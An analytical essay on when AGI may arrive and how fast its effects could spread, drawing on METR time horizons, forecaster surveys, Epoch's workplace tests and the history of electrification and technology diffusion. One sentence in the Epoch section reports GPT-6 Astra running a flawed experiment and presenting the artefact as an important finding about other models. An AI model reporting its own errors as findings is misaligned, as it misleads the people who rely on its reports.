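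Forecasters can extrapolate from past AI progress without a theory of intelligence. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. The time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at the end of 2025. A working year of 2,000 hours is 400 times as long, or nearly nine doublings. AI would reach a time horizon of one working year in late 2028 if each doubling took four months, or at the end of 2030 if each took seven.

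Errors in the human times make little difference to those dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that such errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is slightly more than one doubling, so it would shift the dates by five to eight months. The bigger question is whether a model that can do a year-long software task can do everything else that people do.

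Technology companies' enormous spending is only partly evidence about when AGI will arrive, though some people treat it as a forecast. A company may spend because it fears that a rival will get there first.

The dates have generally moved earlier:

| Source | What it forecasts | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
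| The same surveys | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Cotra's model | AI that transforms the economy | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (another analyst's update, 2025) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, by a demanding definition | | 2050 (June 2026) |

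Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. It does, but the methods are not very independent, because the researchers, Metaculus users and model builders all saw ChatGPT come out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also found that every group had shortened its estimates, but concluded that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

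### What counts as arrival

The first two rows of the table differ by 69 years even though both come from the same survey. A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can outperform people at every task, full automation should not be decades further away. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The survey is also dated, since its respondents answered when GPT-4 was the leading model.

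The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is stricter than most. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050. Someone who held both views would give AGI only a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

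An AI that proves famous theorems but can't plan an advertising campaign wouldn't meet this definition, but it might still be able to break into power grids or do most of the work of AI research. So neither a late date for AGI nor an early date for some easier milestone settles whether premise 2 of the urgency argument is true.

### Forecasts from autumn 2026

In October 2026 the Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed a difficult test in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. His 2025 forecast of three to five years also implied roughly 2028 to 2030, so his expected date has hardly changed.

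Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, puts the probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower standard, requiring roughly the cognitive abilities of an ordinary person. Both men can see models that outsiders can't, but their company benefits if investors and recruits think AGI is close.

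In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel's podcast benefits from interest in AI, but he doesn't run an AI company, so his change of mind is more informative than another short-timeline forecast from one. But his forecast assumes that progress in mathematics will carry over to fields where answers are harder to check.

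Two weeks later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which Ege Erdil disagreed. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert by the end of 2028. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he has a financial reason to hope for faster progress than he predicts.

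Legg and Erdil could both be right, because AI could match an ordinary person in 2027 and still take until 2040 to automate all work. Patel and Erdil disagree more directly, since both discuss AI that beats the best human experts around the end of the decade.

### Is progress speeding up?

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its penalty is −log *p*, and its *loss* is the average penalty. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

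In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI had tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

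The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka welcomed the data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). But OpenAI's pretraining had more or less plateaued for a long time. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years, OpenAI's models improved mostly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, and by learning to reason at length before answering.

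That long flat stretch suggests a more ordinary explanation for the break. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used the computing power it had in reserve. Anthropic's loss curve gives this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before then. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the break may instead be a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

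Even if the acceleration in loss is real, it doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, and that using them better can raise scores without much change in loss.

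METR found separate evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. On an internal capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to cause this:

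1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each contributed half and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must now improve three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the output with the same experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much work.
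3. New methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work.

Cotra estimates four to nine times as much work after allowing for uncertainty in the first two steps, and guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the acceleration keeps compounding, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But METR thinks only that AI was probably the main cause, and it had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative, which Cotra hadn't seen either.

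*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by a pseudonymous blogger, gives a competing explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The speed of progress at the frontier as a whole didn't double twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-off boost a year later, which would explain its speedup without AI's help with research. Epoch AI also found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no change.

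Data from the next year or so should help distinguish these explanations. If the cause was a one-off boost, progress should continue at a steady rate, faster than before. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising, at least until development runs into a bottleneck.

### Models that fail at ordinary work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own work to AI, but it failed every task. Epoch later made a larger set of tests from its staff's regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

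The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so they were not necessarily 65% of the way to replacing anyone. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. In general, the models did well when the task was clearly defined and badly when it took judgement.

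In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. So models with similar index scores can differ widely in how useful they are at work. The leading score also rose by 17 points in about a month, and Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. The tests are good evidence that AI couldn't replace Epoch's staff in November 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

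METR found similar weaknesses when it added open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

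### How earlier deadlines turned out

In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This was a deadline for preparation, not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The United States still led in AI models at the end of that year, whether or not its agencies were ready. A deadline like this can help organise work, but missing it doesn't necessarily mean the opportunity has gone.

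The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by members of the AI Futures Project and others, in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. According to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*, the group's median date for AGI has slipped from 2027 to 2030. In mid-2026, however, the group's estimates moved slightly earlier again. Anthropic told the U.S. government in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast was good for mathematics alone, but too early for the ordinary research work that Epoch tested.

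Sceptics have made large mistakes too. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The model behind the original ChatGPT, released later that year, had a time horizon of 36 seconds. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* puts the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released three years later, at over two hours, at least a 200-fold increase. Several models during that period reached METR's predicted task lengths one to three months early.

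Expert panels also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems, by 2040. An OpenAI model has since solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as gw mentions. That doesn't prove the 30% forecasts wrong, but few of those experts can have expected a solution within about a year.

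Early forecasters mostly assumed that success on tasks with checkable answers would soon spread to everything else, while sceptics often mistook a current weakness for a permanent limit. AI research includes tasks with checkable answers, such as testing whether a new method lowers the loss, but choosing which method to try takes judgement. On this evidence, it seems about as likely as not that AI will do most of the work of AI research by 2030, and considerably less likely that it will be able to do every desk job as well as a good professional by then.

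The errors in both directions are a reason to use a wide range of dates and to be careful about what to conclude from a missed one. If the *AI 2027* scenario happened three years late, it would still fall within the few years that premise 2 requires. Researchers' median estimate moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another year of surprising or disappointing results could move it that far again.

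## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Even if AGI arrives by 2030, the third premise of the urgency argument holds only if AGI's effects follow quickly. Many earlier technologies worked well for decades before they changed the economy much. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through a society, along with the changes in work and institutions that the technology needs.

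### From invention to reorganised work

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides a technology's development and spread into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. Early adopters then start using it. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt, which usually takes longest.

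Delays occur at every stage. A method can do well in tests and still be too unreliable to sell. Some products improve mainly through use, but few people want to use them until they have improved. Narayanan gives self-driving cars as an example of how this can take decades. Buyers also have to learn new skills, and they may need things that the inventor can't supply. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) point out that cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories.

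Economists often describe adoption with an S-shaped curve, which Zvi Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957. The share of adopters at time *t* is

K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where *K* is the share that eventually adopts, *a* sets the starting date and *b* is the speed. Adoption is slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual adopters have joined, and slow again at the end. Getting from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/*b* years.

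The curve counts adopters, but not how much they use the technology. A factory owner who bought one electric motor in 1895 counts as an adopter, even if nothing else in the factory changed.

### How factories went electric

The best-known study of such a delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published in 1990 by the economic historian Paul David. Companies had bought many computers by then, but productivity was growing slowly, and David thought the history of electricity could explain why. At the turn of the century, some twenty years after the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to David's figures as given in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

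*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors had to replace. In most factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and when a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and belts, and thousands of drip oilers that workers had to refill every day.

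Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest alone. In a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The swap made sense where electricity was cheap, such as near a waterfall, but it didn't change how anyone worked.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors in some 40 shops. A manager could now shut down one department without stopping the others, and could put machines that did related work in the same room.

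The last step was to give every machine its own motor and get rid of the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, because the machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment and one motor of moderate size could drive them all. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's heaviest load, so together they often needed five to seven times the capacity. An engineer still defended group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

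Separate motors did save energy, but energy was only a small part of a factory's costs. Fuel for generating electricity came to between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, and overhead cranes could move materials where the shafts had been. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. (Satisfied customers were probably the likeliest to report, so the typical gain may have been smaller.)

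The first column below comes from horsepower data in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which also reprints the economist John Kendrick's productivity indexes for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric share of power driving factory machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
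| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

If electricity was eventually going to drive all the machines, its shares in 1899 and 1929 imply a speed *b* of about 0.14 a year, or about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. The effect on productivity came later still. Output per hour rose by only 12% to 15% in each of the three decades to 1919, though by then electricity already supplied over half the power. Output per hour then rose by 72% in the next ten years. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also began to rise in the 1920s.

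David attributes the slow start mainly to the fact that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound building and a good steam engine would lose money by scrapping them early. Manufacturers also kept buying steam engines. In Devine's data, the capacity of engines driving machines directly grew by half between 1899 and 1909, when electric motors were already well known. David also stresses that people had to work out the details of the new factories in many industries and places, which slowly produced a body of architects and engineers who knew how to design them.

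Electricity was also expensive for a long time. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, write that adoption gained real momentum in 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially. Rates fell partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns, so they could build large power stations and connect them over wide areas.

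David and Wright don't think electricity alone explains the boom of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. Hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often, which suited factories where a careless mistake could stop the whole line. Investment was also high, so companies were building new plants anyway.

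The boom was unusually broad, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. This fits a cause that affected nearly every factory, but electricity and higher wages both did. Data on capital help separate the two. Higher wages alone would normally lead companies to use more capital per worker and get less output from each unit of capital. But industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and this correlation strengthened during the 1920s. Electrification therefore probably mattered a great deal, but nobody can say how much later the boom would have come if immigration had continued.

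### Adoption lags in many countries

One technology in one country is a weak basis for a general rule. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) used data from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. Records of when a technology first reached a country are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of its later growth there.

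In their model, a country that has only just adopted a technology gains a lot from each new version, and these gains shrink as versions accumulate. After allowing for income and a general trend, the logarithm of a country's use of a technology contains a term

c × ln(t − T),

where *T* is the year of adoption. Its contribution to growth is *c*/(*t* − *T*), so it is four times as large five years after adoption as it is after twenty. If use is still rising steeply but slowing down fast, the country probably started recently. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention.

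For steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years. Each adoption date is when the country would have had to start using the ships to produce the growth in its later records, rather than when the first steamship entered a harbour there.

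The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. The version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010 gives an average of 45. Lags varied widely, more by technology than by country. When one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and lags began shrinking long before computers.

The estimates are rough. Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of them because they implied adoption more than ten years before the invention. They also fitted part of the model to American data and assumed that it held everywhere. The downward trend seems more reliable than any single date, since it appears across all 15 technologies and has about the same slope before and after 1950. But they acknowledge that it can't continue in a straight line.

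Fink and colleagues have since extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their averages are:

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
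| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Digital technologies spread faster than the older ones, but solar power and electric cars did not, so a technology's age alone doesn't explain how fast it spread. Solar panels and electric cars had to compete with cheap, established alternatives, and both needed heavy investment in equipment.

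The start dates also make the comparison uneven. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, after engineers had spent years developing it. If they had dated 4G from its first prototypes, its lag would be longer. The 4G data also include everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

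A short lag means only that a country started using a technology early. Fink and colleagues' estimates imply that, among countries that had adopted the technology, developing economies used the internet about 44% as intensively as advanced ones, and cars 24% as intensively. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies, found that the adoption lags of poor and rich countries converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. The newest mobile networks are an exception, as developing economies use them at least as intensively as advanced ones.

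### Computers, the internet and a fast case

Personal computers and the internet each reached half of the countries in Comin and Hobijn's data in less than 15 years. The economic effects took longer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The BBC article *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that in the 1980s the combined productivity of labour and capital was growing at its slowest rate for decades, slower than in the Great Depression.

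American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about 25 years after Intel's first microprocessor. By then companies had the internet as well as computers, and their staff had learned to use both. Pethokoukis thinks the boom made David's comparison with electricity look prescient. It was a good prediction, but one boom is not enough evidence that every important technology follows the same timetable.

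Some of the changes came through new companies, which had no old routines to give up, just as new factories in the 1920s had no shafts to scrap. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found that American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. But companies are always being founded, and most of these were not computer businesses, so the 42% doesn't measure the effect of computers. Esposito and Zhang also compared industries and found that older firms had lost ground by 1982 in those more exposed to automation. The corresponding gain for newer firms by 1998 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

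4G spread fastest because most of the slow steps were unnecessary. Phone companies already had customers, masts and shops, and people already knew how to use a mobile phone. Once an operator had upgraded its equipment, millions of people were within reach of the new network without reorganising anything. Personal computers could also spread quickly, but an office that used them as typewriters gained little, as did a mill that used a motor to turn its old shafts.

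### Whether pioneers gained lasting power

People who believe in an AI race usually assume that the country that builds the decisive systems first will gain the most power. An older theory in international relations, held by scholars such as George Modelski and William Thompson, supports this assumption. They argue that countries rise by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, called a leading sector. The pioneer collects most of the profits while the industry is young, spends them on further innovation and military strength, and keeps its lead until the next important industry emerges.

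The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the leading-sector theory. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership has gone to the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely. In his account, the gains come later than in the leading-sector theory, because many industries have to adapt first, but they extend across the whole economy. Ding thinks a country benefits most from a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to use, rather than from a few brilliant inventors.

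Ding tests the two theories on three periods. Accounts of the first industrial revolution usually treat cotton as the leading sector. Ding puts more weight on the spread of metal machinery through many British trades, helped by widespread practical training in mechanics. France had excellent scientists but fewer people with this training.

In the second industrial revolution, before the First World War, Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry and was strong in electrical equipment, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing, and to the country's broad training of mechanical engineers. He argues that electricity came too late to explain America's rise, and Devine's figures support him, since steam still provided most of the power in American factories in 1909.

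The third case is the most useful test, because many people at the time expected a different result. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and some American observers feared that Japan would become the leading economy, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American businesses used computers more widely and American universities trained many more software engineers.

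Comin and Hobijn's estimates partly support Ding. Japan's long rise after the 1860s, and the later growth of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, coincided with much shorter adoption lags. None of these economies had invented most of the technologies they adopted. Differences in when countries adopted technologies seem to account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

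But rich countries can also afford to adopt things sooner, so some of the relationship may come from wealth leading to earlier adoption. Japan is hard to explain by lags alone. Its lags for technologies invented in the twentieth century were about as short as America's, yet it didn't overtake the United States. If Ding is right, the difference must be in how thoroughly the two countries used computers after adopting them.

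Other explanations for Japan's disappointment include its financial crash around 1990 and a population about half the size of America's. Supporters of the leading-sector theory can also reply that the United States kept its lead in software and microprocessors, which turned out to be more valuable than memory chips. With only three cases, the conclusion depends heavily on which technology a historian considers the important one, and that is much easier to judge afterwards. Ding's theory fits the Japanese case better than a simple count of which country dominated which industry in 1985, but it isn't proven.

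If he is right, the country that first builds AGI may gain less than the country that gets the most people to use it well, and the contest would probably last for decades. Beijing's emphasis on AI in factories and hospitals would then be a serious bid for economic power, even without a project to build AGI. But his cases concern productivity, so they offer little evidence about a system that gave its owner a decisive weapon within months.

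### Which delays AI could shorten

Predicting AI's timetable from history requires choosing a starting date. In Devine's chronology, a generator powered a motor in 1873, factories first used electric motors in 1883, and Westinghouse sold a practical alternating-current motor in 1892. Electricity came to supply more than half of factory power shortly before 1919, about 46, 36 or 27 years after those dates. The starting point for AI could likewise be the first neural networks, the transformer in 2017 or ChatGPT in 2022.

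It is also unclear which technologies belong in the comparison. David and Wright complain that economists now list so many general-purpose technologies, from the waterwheel to the laser, that "history may not have been long enough" for so many revolutions. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their averages leave out technologies that never caught on, so they make adoption look faster than it would across all promising inventions.

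In *Computer and Dynamo*, David defended comparing computers with electricity against sceptics who told him the two had little in common. But he stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances and earlier choices, and he never treated electrification as a fixed timetable. The causes of the delay in electrification are therefore more useful for judging AI than its length. If one of those causes is missing in the case of AI, there is less reason to expect the delay.

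Factories were slow to switch to electric power mainly because their existing equipment was too good to throw away. Much of AI is software that runs on computers people already own, so old equipment delays it far less in an office than in a steelworks. Factories also had to wait for cheap electricity, and AI companies need a lot of electricity too, as well as chips and data centres. Laws, distrust and managers' habits can slow the spread of any technology.

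Unlike the electric motor and other earlier technologies, a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of its own adoption, such as designing factories, training workers and writing instructions, and could do it in thousands of companies at once. A shortage like the one David describes, of experienced factory architects, might then disappear quickly. Narayanan thinks adoption will still happen at human speed, because people and organisations have to change as well as software.

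Both views can be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology takes 30 years to transform an industry, with 15 years of designing and learning followed by 15 years of replacing equipment and changing laws. If AI makes only the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 16.5 years. The total falls to three years only if AI makes both parts ten times faster. An industry that needs little new equipment and faces few legal obstacles could therefore change within a few years of getting AI that can install itself, while hospitals, power grids and heavy industry would probably take much longer.

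## How fast AI is spreading and which effects do not wait for it

The best-known case for slow change is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if researchers could improve the models as fast as they liked. They therefore dispute premise 3 of the urgency argument. News about premise 2 hardly bears on their view, and even a brilliant new model wouldn't refute it. Some readers came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing. In a later guide in their newsletter, which has the same title as the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had possibly misunderstood the view.

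### Why adoption might take decades

Organisations are slow to trust new methods where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex tool, from the health-records company Epic, was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

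Some skills also take a long time to learn outside a laboratory. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve far more slowly because they have to practise on real roads with people on them. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace, and privacy rules can stop companies from pooling what their systems learn.

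People's habits also slow the spread of AI. OpenAI can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but according to the guide in AI as Normal Technology, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried one on a given day. Even a popular tool may speed up a step that isn't the bottleneck. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and better software alone wouldn't change that.

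### The replies

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues reply that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. A hospital may hold months of meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, while its doctors type their treatment plans into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

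The two figures probably differ because "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis. Doctors started using chatbots without waiting for their hospitals, as the AI Futures Project says. But a rise of one percentage point in a year is very slow for a tool that costs little or nothing to try.

A more important reply is that capable AI, unlike the electric motor, could do much of the work of installing itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a mostly sympathetic account of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. Alexander and colleagues similarly think that bringing a language model into existing work is almost as easy as a lawyer consulting a paralegal.

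An AI that could learn on the job would avoid some of the delays. A new employee also starts without an organisation's unwritten knowledge, but usually picks up enough of it within months by asking questions and making mistakes. If an AI could do the same, it would also be delayed by months, and the company could then make as many copies of the trained AI as it liked. But the AI would still need permission for work such as treating patients, someone to take the blame when it went wrong, and often new equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the important limits are of this kind, outside the AI, so a better design can't remove them. Alexander and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could also help its owners get past bureaucratic obstacles.

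AI models in 2026 are not yet good at setting themselves up in a workplace. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, they still failed at tasks that required judgement, and fitting into an unfamiliar organisation requires a lot of judgement. This reply to Narayanan and Kapoor therefore depends on AI getting close to AGI. Slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence about how fast companies would adopt a much better one.

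Competition could also make AI spread faster. Second Thoughts mentions nimble start-ups, countries with few rules, and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. Breaking the rules worked when people drove the cars, but it failed with self-driving cars, which could kill someone through a software error. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously careless about safety, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and the company had to sell it. Cruise, another aggressive developer, lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader.

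*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with personal computers. It argues that AI is more like search engines and smartphones, which took off in years. On this view, we can learn something about institutions from slow adoption, but very little about AI. The essay still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. They, in turn, concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

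### What the 2026 figures measure

Some statistics suggest that AI is spreading very fast, and others that it is spreading slowly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's guide to the figures, distinguishes between measures of whether companies say they use AI, whether they pay for it and how much they gain from it.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys the broadest range of firms, sending questions to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until autumn 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and this broader question, rather than any growth in use, raised the share to 17% or 18%.

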